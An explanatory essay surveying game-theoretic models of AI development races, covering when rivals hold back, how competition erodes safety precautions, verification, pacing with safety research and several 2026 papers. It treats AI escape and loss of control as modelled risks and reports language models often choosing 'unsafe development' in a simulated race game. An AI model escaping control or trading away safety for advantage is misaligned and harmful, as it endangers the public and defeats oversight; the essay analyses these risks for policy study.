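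Holding back is harder to justify with more rivals. If each of ten developers is 90% likely to hold back and they decide independently, the chance that all of them do is only 35%. When the danger is 20%, a developer needs a 44% chance to justify holding back, even assuming that adding rivals doesn't change the payoffs.

Some rivals may want to race. If winning has a payoff of 10 and losing a payoff of -2, both sides prefer racing to pausing whenever the danger is below about 4%. This game is called deadlock, and it lasts until someone persuades them that the danger is greater. People who expect AI to benefit nearly everyone, as Barnett and colleagues do, are likely to see the situation this way.

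The people who run companies may also value the outcomes differently than states do. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive today will die without some great medical advance. He finds that under many of the assumptions he tries, people now living should accept even a high chance of catastrophe. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should take bigger risks than humanity as a whole.

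Suppose an ageing company head values winning at 60 because he hopes AI will extend his life. If everything else stays the same, *q\** rises from 10% to 40%. But a rival's AI might extend his life too, so he might value losing the race at 50. He would then be glad to see both companies race at any danger below about 38%. He could seem determined to win when he mainly wants somebody to finish soon. In the comments on the August 2026 essay, its author accepts that company heads may think about life extension, but doubts that most government decision-makers do. If so, a company and its government could disagree about whether there is a dilemma to solve.

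Rivals may also disagree because one is ahead of the other. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states with different chances of winning, and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They find that closely matched states are the most tempted to cut corners. When one state is well ahead, it pauses under some conditions, because it fears catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because the pause gives it a chance to catch up. Neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt describes this case, since the two states have different best choices.

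Roussel and colleagues think that joint pauses are becoming more likely because people increasingly fear loss of control. They cite expert statements and polls, including one in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This is good evidence of public worry, but weaker evidence of how much of a lead a government would give up to reduce the danger. In their model, that trade-off decides the outcome.

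### When a second racer makes things worse

Both the August 2026 essay and the RAND report assume that a second racer adds no danger once one side is racing, so racing is always the best reply to a rival who races. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those that others could change. The essay's author accepts in the comments that the result changes if the loser's AI can also cause a disaster.

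The change can be large. Suppose that each side's AI has an independent chance *q* of escaping, and that one escape is enough to ruin both sides. If *q* is 20% and both build, the chance of disaster is 36% and each side's payoff is −32.4. A side that holds back while its rival builds does better, with a payoff of −26. With *W* at 10 and *D* at −90, holding back becomes a dominant strategy once *q* exceeds about 11%. If both sides believe that the danger is that high and that their own AI would add to it, they don't need to trust each other to hold back.

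Grace points out that almost nobody eats sand, even though no treaty forbids it, because people know it would do them no good. If building AI were as plainly bad for whoever did it, spreading good information might be enough to prevent it. She admits that people with mistaken beliefs or unusual values would still be a problem.

In one of Grace's more detailed models, restraint can be the best reply to a rival who is racing all-out. The model gives unaligned AI a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. Half of whatever safety one side achieves also protects the other. A side that puts all its effort into safety has no chance of winning, but it brings its reckless rival halfway to full safety. With the values Grace gives to the outcomes, that added safety is worth more than the lost chance of winning. This result depends on the rival using the safety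 work, and a friend in one of the conversations she recounts doubts that it would. Grace claims only that the right speed is far from obvious, because it depends on many numbers that nobody knows well.

### What verification has to do

A stag hunt can still end in a race if neither side sees enough danger to hold back regardless of what the other does. The August 2026 essay argues that a treaty would not strictly need enforcement, because neither side would want to break it while the other complied, but that verification and assurance would be hard. Abraham and colleagues agree that in every version of their game, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will want to accelerate too.

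Imperfect verification can still help. Suppose a side thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival is holding back, slightly less than the 44% it needs to hold back itself when the danger is 20%. Inspectors who have a 70% chance of detecting a secret programme, if one exists, then find nothing. An honest rival would always pass and a cheating one would pass 30% of the time, so the side's confidence should rise to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3), or 69%, which is enough for it to hold back. If the danger were 12%, it would need 82% confidence and would still race.

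In a prisoner's dilemma, the same inspection would have to be backed by a penalty for cheating, because at a danger of 5%, a side that is completely sure its rival won't build still gains 5 by building. If inspectors catch cheats seven times in ten, the penalty has to be more than about 7. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that any change to the payoffs that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt. They also expect distrust between companies to make cooperation harder, because each is less likely to think that the others will reciprocate.

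Some arguments for cooperation assume the trust they are meant to produce. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) score the possible outcomes of a race between two nations. They raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because deterrence and cooperation would reduce the dangers, and this turns the game into a stag hunt. But a country gets the benefits of cooperation only if its rival cooperates too, and it can't count on the full 5 until it has some way to check that its rival is doing so.

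## How rivalry affects the care developers take

A developer that has decided to build AI still has to choose how careful to be. It can spend months testing a system before releasing it, or skip most of the tests and release it sooner. Rivalry could make AI more dangerous by encouraging developers to skip tests, even if nobody could have stopped AI from being developed. The size of this effect depends on what each developer gains by being less careful and what it thinks its rivals are doing.

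### A race in which care costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the other teams took.

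A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster caused by any team at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards its rivals. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

The number *µ* measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. A team that drops every precaution raises its score by 1. If *µ* is 2, the gap in capability between the most and least capable teams can be as large as 2.

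Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, the leader is 0.3 ahead and *e* is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the laggard can let it win, which is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to the laggard. Or the laggard can lower its own safety level to just under 0.5 and finish first, which is worth almost 0.5. Overtaking is better for the laggard, so the leader has to lower its own safety level to stay ahead. The leader can stop at 0.6, because the laggard then expects 0.3 whether it gives way or overtakes. The leader wins, with a 40% chance of disaster. Without the laggard, which never finishes first in this model, the leader would have taken every precaution.

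In general, a leader that is ahead by Δ chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or takes every precaution if Δ is larger than *e*. To get the overall chance of disaster, Armstrong and colleagues average over all the leads that could arise. For two teams, and *µ* at least as large as *e*, their formula simplifies to

*e*/*µ* − *e*²/(3*µ*²).

If *e* is 1 and *µ* is 2, the chance of disaster is 1/2 − 1/12, or about 42%. The table compares this case with others, using the formulas for teams that know less about capabilities.

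| Teams | *e* | *µ* | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The percentages are useful only for comparison, because the model assumes that a team that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. If taking no precautions led to disaster only 10% of the time, the laggard in the example would risk less by being careless, and the leader would have to lower its safety level to 0.3 to stay ahead. The chance of disaster would be only 7%. So developers who think the danger is small may take less care, even though the race as a whole is safer. The model also gives no team the option of stopping.

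### Hostility and the number of rivals

More enmity makes the race more dangerous because a team that hates losing will take larger risks to avoid it. This holds as long as teams care who wins. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could reduce enmity by sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. OpenAI has tried to do this by promising to help a trustworthy rival that is close to AGI.

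Enmity can also change which races are the most dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams that know each other's capabilities take the most risk when they are nearly level. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, study when states deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, the laggard doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. According to a summary by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), a wide gap lowers the danger in the 2022 model when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. Whether a long American lead over China is reassuring or alarming would therefore depend on how hostile the two countries are.

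Adding teams raises the danger in most versions of the Armstrong model. With two teams that know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by a third of *µ* on average. With five, its average lead over the runner-up is only a sixth of *µ*, so it has to skip more precautions to stay in front. This assumes that every new team is as likely as the others to be the most capable. A weak newcomer would hardly affect the leader's lead.

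If each team knows only its own capability, more teams can even make the race safer. Only weak teams cut corners, because strong teams expect to win anyway. When skill matters a lot, a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. With *e* at 1 and *µ* at 8, the chance of disaster is 2.1% with two teams and 1.6% with five.

A new competitor usually brings money and staff, so it is hard to tell the effect of more rivals from the effect of more resources. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) separates the two by keeping the industry's total resources fixed. Each firm divides its share between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which reduces the risk of catastrophe. When more firms share the same resources, the industry as a whole puts more into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. One plausible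 reason is that a firm with many rivals will probably lose, and its safety work is mostly wasted if another firm reaches AGI first.

The paper's model also has a critical market size, above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In smaller markets, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on danger depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. A rule that limits computing power could thus make AGI safer in one market and more dangerous in another. Mergers also look better in this model than in ordinary competition policy, although the paper finds that they improve welfare only in some circumstances.

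### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. In their model, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that doesn't know whether it is ahead or behind can't tell whether cutting corners would help it win or just make its victory more dangerous. They thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

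Developers now know much more about one another's capabilities, because they can test one another's released models. This can make them more or less reckless than if they knew only their own capability, depending on values such as enmity and *µ*. When teams learn about each other, the danger rises from 33% to 42% at an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 2, but falls from 56% to 42% at an enmity of 0.5 and a *µ* of 1.

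The Armstrong model leaves out luck, since the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager add it in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which models two states competing for a dangerous military technology. A state's chance of winning depends on its lead and on what they call the race's decisiveness, *m*. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's has a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 73% if *m* is 10 and 99% if *m* is 50.

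More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small advantage gained by cutting corners is more likely to decide the outcome. Decisiveness also affects whether races are safer when rivals know each other's capabilities. Rivals who learn that they are far apart may feel less pressure to cut corners, while those who learn that they are nearly level may drop their precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect outweighs the first only when the race is highly decisive. In the example they plot, this happens when *m*, the measure of decisiveness, is above about 6, the level at which a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. Below that, public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer than secrecy does.

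They expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is a version of an existing one, and low when nobody knows which ideas will work. Much of AI development seems to be the first kind, since developers know that training a similar model with more computing power will usually produce a better one. If AGI needs an unknown breakthrough, the last part of the race would be less decisive, and developers would gain less by cutting corners.

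Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb to illustrate this. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. As the estimates converged, the American government became confident that it could build one, and by 1944 the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of the country's GDP. The project went ahead with the first test although Edward Teller had feared that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The sequence fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because the United States also entered the war in those years and calculations before the test had shown that Teller's fear was improbable.

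A final result concerns races in which the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster, for example because both sides run dangerous tests. If both sides' precautions count equally, enmity is complete and neither side knows its capability, each side chooses half the safety level it would choose if only the winner's precautions mattered. The exception is a side that would then have had more than enough incentive to take every precaution. Each side is less careful because its own precautions provide only part of its protection, and the rest depends on its rival. In the earlier model, where each side's AI might escape, a second source of danger had the opposite effect because it could persuade a side not to build at all. A shared danger can therefore discourage a developer from joining the race while making those already in it less careful.

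None of these models considers whether information helps rivals trust each other, though Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy could hinder an agreement to slow down. Learning that a rival is close behind is also different from learning that it is keeping its promises.

### Short races and long ones

Care also depends on how soon developers expect the race to end. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) model a race with a fixed number of development steps and a prize of 10,000 at the end. Developers also share an income of 4 in each round, in proportion to their speed. A careful developer pays 1 per round for safety. A careless one pays nothing and moves 1.5 times as fast, but it may lose everything in a setback. It may also be caught in any round and lose that round's income. Simulated developers gradually copy whichever strategy earns more.

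If the race takes 100 steps, the prize is worth 100 per step, which is much more than the income. Two careful developers each expect half the prize. Two careless developers expect the same share but finish 1.5 times as fast, so they earn 1.5 times as much per round if they avoid a setback. Both therefore do better when both are careless if the chance of a setback is below 33%, a situation known as deadlock.

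When the chance of a setback is between 33% and 67%, developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, because a careless developer takes the whole prize from a careful one. Above 67%, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each developer does best to be careful if its rival is careful too. But carelessness still spreads until the chance of a setback reaches 78%, because below that level a developer would have to be more than 50% confident that its rival is careful for care to be the better choice.

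In a short race, carelessness prevails across a wider range of risk levels when more than two teams compete, because a single careless team can win the prize and a larger group is more likely to include one.

If the race takes a million steps, the prize is worth only 0.01 per step. Developers then depend mainly on their income, and speed matters much less than the chance of being caught. Suppose that chance is 50% per round. Careful developers do well at any level of setback risk, because they collect the whole income whenever a careless rival is caught. But when the chance of a setback is below a third, everyone would earn more if they were all careless. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking in a long race.

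That advice is based only on the developers' own earnings. Another version of the analysis includes the harm a setback does to other participants in the race, but no version includes harm to the public. The advice might suit a technology whose failures bankrupt its makers, but it can't justify taking risks with people who have no share in the profits.

The length of the race affects developers' care mainly through how long they expect it to last. A developer that thinks AGI is two years away has more reason to be careless than one that expects to sell products for another thirty years, even if both have the same technology and rivals. Confident predictions that the race will end soon could therefore make developers less careful, even if the predictions are wrong.

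### People in the same race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned this kind of model into a game for people. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each playing a company. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. An unsafe move also earned more in that round, 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so the average game would last nine rounds.

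The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and the two players split it if they tied. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers kept what they had earned in the rounds. The next table gives a player's expected earnings in a nine-round game under some simple strategies.

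| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both always safe** | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| **Unsafe once, rival always safe** | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| **Always unsafe, rival always safe** | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| **Both always unsafe** | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| **Always safe, rival always unsafe** | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses in advance. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected players who accepted bigger gambles in a separate task to choose unsafe development more often. The results supported neither hypothesis, and the difference between the 60% and 90% groups was practically zero. One possible reason, judging by the table, is that a single unsafe move is enough to beat a careful rival and is almost as profitable at a maximum risk of 90% as at 60%.

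After seeing how these players behaved, Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group, whose members chose unsafe development somewhat more often than the others. (One caption in the paper reverses this result, but the test statistics and the regression both support it.) So people responded to risk when the difference was large enough, although this comparison was not part of the original plan.

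They then looked for other patterns in the 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onwards. A player whose opponent had just made an unsafe move was more likely to make one too. The regression coefficient was 0.607, which means the odds were about 1.8 times as high, equivalent to a rise from a 50% chance of an unsafe move to about 65%. This estimate applies to players who had just made a safe move themselves and were in an average position in the race.

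The paper takes its title from the idea that falling behind makes people reckless, but the evidence for this is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, a player's odds of making an unsafe move were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead. This result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first moves. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect reversed, and players who were ahead were slightly more likely to make another. In the simpler regressions, which did not distinguish between these situations, being behind had no clear effect.

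These analyses are exploratory, meaning the researchers chose them after seeing the data. Anyone who looks at enough combinations of previous moves, positions and risk levels will find some that seem significant by chance. A pattern found this way is a good reason to run another experiment but not strong evidence by itself. The result on copying is better supported than the one on falling behind, because its *p*-value was 0.002 and people also often copy their opponents in repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

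Even the copying effect weakens in the statistical model that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline level of risk-taking. The coefficient for the opponent's last move falls to 0.282, or odds about 1.3 times as high, and is no longer significant at the usual level. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players were reckless throughout. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution against treating any of these associations as cause and effect.

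A larger limitation is that every participant had a rival. No group played alone or for a smaller prize, so the experiment can't show that competition made anyone less careful. It shows how people behaved within one competition, with small stakes and a risk that fell only on themselves. Company heads who cut corners on a dangerous AI system also risk other people's lives, which might make them more cautious, or less cautious if they won't have to pay for the damage.

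### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven AI language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe moves was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models. The human average was 56%.

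Some models played more rigidly than their averages suggest. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe development almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. People varied much more. When Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven common patterns of play, human players appeared in all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. A model whose average is close to the human one, such as GPT-5.4-nano, is therefore not a good substitute for human participants.

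It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated an expected payoff correctly only 17%. The larger models may do better, but their choices are hard to interpret without the same test.

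Races with three to five players did not show that more rivals make models more reckless. GPT-5-nano's rate of unsafe moves was 16% with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, and GPT-5.4-nano's stayed between 84% and 87%. The payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players, so these figures are a poor test of the theory.

A sentence describing the attitude to risk of the company's executive had a much larger effect. Pham and colleagues used six levels, from very cautious to very bold, and moving from the lowest to the highest raised the rate of unsafe moves by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The description could also reverse the effect of position. Without one, GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. With the boldest descriptions, the figures were 63% and 50%, perhaps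 because a player that often makes unsafe moves is more likely to be in the lead.

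## When rivals would slow down without being forced

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* (2026) with this exchange and ask why coordination should be hard when both men want it.

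Amodei doubts that rivals can bind one another to hold back together, and this doubt is the fourth step of the argument from incentives. But rivals who can watch each other and change speed may not need a binding agreement. Most of the models so far leave this out, because developers in them choose once and cannot adjust afterwards.

### Keeping pace with safety research

In their later paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. The firms face no danger while both stay at or below the threshold. Once either passes it, both face a hazard rate of disaster, which would permanently end both firms' profits. The danger continues during a pause until safety research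 catches up. Pacing, in this model, means advancing along the threshold at speed *g*.

A firm's profit grows at an annual rate *a* when it races, and its rival's racing reduces that rate by *b*, which is smaller than *a*. Each firm's profit therefore grows at *a* − *b* if both race, and at *g*(*a* − *b*) if both pace.

In the simplest version, the hazard rate is a constant *h* anywhere above the threshold. An income that grows steadily is worth its current level divided by the discount rate minus the growth rate, and a constant hazard works like extra discounting. For firms that start level on the threshold, with a discount rate of *r*, the values in years of current profit are:

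- both pace: 1 / (*r* − *g*(*a* − *b*))
- both race: 1 / (*r* + *h* − (*a* − *b*))

Both firms do at least as well by pacing as by racing when *h* is at least (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*), the profit growth each gives up by pacing. If safety advances at half the firms' top speed and joint racing raises profits by 10% a year, the threshold is 5% a year.

Suppose *a* is 0.3, *b* is 0.2 and the discount rate is 0.2. The table gives a firm's value, again in years of current profit.

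| Hazard rate per year | Both pace | Both race | Race while the rival keeps pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3%** | 6.7 | 7.7 | 33.3 |
| **10%** | 6.7 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| **20%** | 6.7 | 3.3 | 5.0 |

At 10%, both firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing. That preference alone doesn't make pacing an equilibrium, because a firm that raced while its rival kept pacing would be worth 10.0. To deter this, the rival has to notice and race in reply, which leaves the firm that raced first with only 5.0. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the firms see each other's progress immediately, pacing can last whenever both prefer it to joint racing.

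Racing can be an equilibrium too. If its rival will race whatever happens, a leader that paces gives up (1 − *g*)*a* of its own growth without slowing the rival. It will slow down alone only if the hazard is above (1 − *g*)*a*, which is 15% in the example. So when the hazard is below 5%, the firms can race but cannot sustain permanent pacing, and between 5% and 15% they can do either. Above 15%, racing everywhere is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm that was ahead would rather slow down. If the hazard grows as the gap between capability and safety widens, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would reduce the payoff from racing by the same amount.

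In the middle range, firms play a stag hunt over time. They can get stuck in the bad equilibrium, where both race, even when a firm would lose only slightly by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead considers pacing until its rival catches up and then racing again. If the rival never slows, this would lower the firm's value by only about 1.5%, but that is enough to keep it racing.

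Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, because firms give up less growth to keep pace with it. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 2% and 6%. Patience also favours pacing when the hazard grows during a race, since patient firms give more weight to the dangerous later years. If *b* rises from 0.2 to 0.28, the lower cutoff drops from 5% to 1%, but the upper one stays at 15%. Firms whose progress hurts each other more have more to gain from a truce, but there is also a wider range of hazards in which they get one only if each expects the other to keep it.

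Fudenberg and Koh show that perpetual racing is the only outcome if risk is low and *r* + *h* is above (*a*² + *b*²) / (*a* − *b*). In the example, this bound is 130% a year, far more than any ordinary firm's discount rate. If *a* were 0.11 and *b* 0.01, it would be about 12%. When risk is low but *r* + *h* is not above the bound, they have ruled out permanent pacing from the threshold but not every temporary slowdown.

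Whether firms slow down also depends on where they start. Firms already above the threshold have to pause until safety research catches up, with their profits flat and the danger still present. In the example, two evenly matched firms would do this only if the wait were shorter than about 2.3 years at a 10% hazard, or four years at 20%. If the wait were longer, they would do better to keep racing, so a long period of neglecting safety can remove the incentive to return to it.

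These thresholds all assume that a firm cares only about profit, so all it loses in a disaster is its future income. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that also cared about harm to society would slow down more readily. The model is hard to apply to real developers because nobody can measure how far safety research lags behind capability or how much hazard that gap creates.

### What rivals need to see

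AI developers often use a system internally before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed delay between building a system and releasing it. The rival learns of the system only on release, which is also when the profits and the danger begin. A firm can use the delay to build a lead that its rival's later response cannot erase.

In the example with a 10% hazard, pacing remains an equilibrium if the delay is no longer than about four years. At 6%, just above the lower cutoff, the limit is about eight months. Above 15%, pacing remains an equilibrium with any delay, because racing past a rival isn't worthwhile even if the rival keeps pacing. But with any delay, both firms racing from the start is also an equilibrium, however high the hazard, because a firm that is level with a racing rival cannot make anyone safer by slowing down alone.

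Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from revealing their internal progress, for instance to embedded evaluators from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Their model probably understates the case for doing so because it assumes a system is harmless until release, whereas a real one might escape or cause damage during testing.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that a race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a result that Roussel and colleagues describe as an information hazard. But Armstrong's teams choose their precautions once, so they can't reward a rival for holding back or punish it for speeding up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn during the race whether the other is still holding back, and they can respond. An inspector's report that no larger system is in training could therefore help keep both sides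 slow, though developers may find it hard to allow such inspections without revealing how capable their systems are.

*Racing to Ruin* shows that even firms that monitor each other well may stop late. In its model, development itself creates the danger, and a firm that stops cannot start again. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the race ends, because a firm that stops knows that its rival will then want to stop too. But in a simple case where each further year of development raises a firm's profits by 30%, both firms continue until the hazard rate for a disaster reaches 30% a year. A monopolist would stop at the same point. Coordination has removed the effect of rivalry in this case, but the firms are still willing to risk a disaster because they would lose only their profits.

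When news of a stop arrives late, each firm would like the other to stop first. If it arrives very late, both may race until disaster strikes. Fudenberg and Koh also model firms that suspect their rival is a fanatic who will never stop. In a version where the firms would be better off stopping at once, low trust makes racing to disaster the only equilibrium. With moderate trust, they may stop immediately or race forever. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

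Better monitoring can discourage firms from stopping immediately when trust between them is moderate. It reduces what a firm loses by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so a firm that would have stopped unconditionally may now wait, and so may its rival. Immediate stopping becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough. A partly developed inspection system could therefore be worse than none, though this result depends on the firms starting with a particular level of trust.

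### The cost of racing in Gan's model

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) uses a scenario with three developers to examine how much slower they would go if they chose their speed together. The scenario runs from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. The safety share is fixed at 5%, and each developer chooses one capability share for the whole period.

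Safety knowledge builds up over time and makes every later system less dangerous, so arriving later can reduce the total danger. A catastrophe caused by any of the three developers ruins them all. If they survive, one of them wins a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a developer's chances of winning it. A one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

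The developers race because of two forces, the contest for the prize and an externality, in that each developer counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. The next table shows what happens when Gan removes one or both of these forces. A common rule, which sets the capability share that maximises the developers' joint payoff, removes both.

| | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
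|---|---|---|---|
| **Racing** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **No externality** | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| **No contest** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Common rule** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule nearly halts capability research. Progress continues largely because computing power doubles every six months in the scenario. A milder rule that may delay the end by no more than 12 months leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

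Gan explains the gap by asking how much a month's delay must reduce the total hazard over the period before developers accept it. Under the common rule, the required reduction is 0.25%, which is the monthly discount rate. A racing developer requires 8.3%. It counts only a third of the reduction, so discounting alone triples its requirement to 0.75%. The remaining 7.5% comes from the chance of losing the prize.

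The share of the extra danger due to the contest depends on which force Gan removes first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap, but if Gan removes the externality first, the contest accounts for only 39%. The average over both orders is 65%. The forces multiply each other because a developer that counts a third of the danger gives three times as much relative weight to every gain from speed, including the prize. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe under racing to 25%, the contest's average share falls to 44%, and the externality becomes slightly more important.

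None of these figures is a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing developers put half their computing power into capability research, and then sets the strength of the contest so that they choose to do so. The calculation therefore shows how strong competition would have to be, given the other assumptions, for developers to make that choice. It can't show that competition explains how fast real developers go.

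For some inputs, no contest produces the assumed behaviour. This happens if the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months, because the same danger is packed into less time and staying in the period longer adds more risk. It also happens if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, because impatience and the externality alone then push developers past the 50% share. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, though the researchers were answering a broader question than what happens in a full-speed race. If safety researchers learned nothing as time passed, delay would only prolong the danger, and even the common rule would not slow development.

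### One developer, an accord and open research

If only one developer cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35% and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This is 27% of the improvement from a common rule. The other two still want the prize, and either can cause a catastrophe that ruins everyone.

Still, a fall of 18 percentage points is large enough to count against the claim that restraint by one developer changes little. The developer that slows down would bear most of the burden of that fall by giving up much of its chance of winning. Rivals' responses also depend on the prize. When developers are level in the race and one slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too if the prize is large enough compared with the value of surviving without it, and speed up if it is smaller.

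Gan argues that a voluntary pledge to follow the common rule would collapse, since each developer would gain by breaking it. Fudenberg and Koh's firms face a similar temptation and resist it when a rival can see them speed up and respond. Gan's developers can't respond, because each chooses one share for the whole period. He acknowledges that the result could change if developers could adjust their strategies over time. His scenario illustrates well what rivals lose by racing, but it is weaker evidence that they cannot stop without a law.

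He applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which six companies promised internal safety controls and outside audits. The accord doesn't limit speed, so in the model each developer has as much to gain from hurrying as before. If the audits led every developer to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, each would put the remaining 75% of its computing power into capability research. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule, it would be 4%.

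Outside auditors might do more than this if they also reported how fast each company was advancing, since rivals could then match one another's pace. But Gan notes that the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results.

Open research does much better in his model, at least in an ideal form where every developer immediately publishes each capability finding. Nobody can get ahead, so the contest disappears. Each developer's work also advances everyone's systems equally, so a developer deciding whether to speed up weighs the whole danger against the whole benefit of earlier arrival, as the group would. The developers therefore choose the same slow pace as under the common rule.

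Real open-source releases fall well short of this. A company can publish late, which restores its head start for a while, or keep its best work private. Foreign rivals can read the findings too. The only catastrophe in Gan's model is loss of control, so the calculation also leaves out the risk of someone deliberately misusing published research.

### When holding back saves nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion: a larger catastrophe does nothing to deter a race. He models two countries, each deciding whether to deploy AGI before the other. Deployment costs *I*. The AGI is safe with probability *π*, in which case the first to deploy gains *V* and the other gets nothing. Otherwise both lose *D*. The expected payoffs are:

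- deploy first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- let the rival deploy first: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares them. Deploying first is better whenever *πV* exceeds *I*, however large *D* is.

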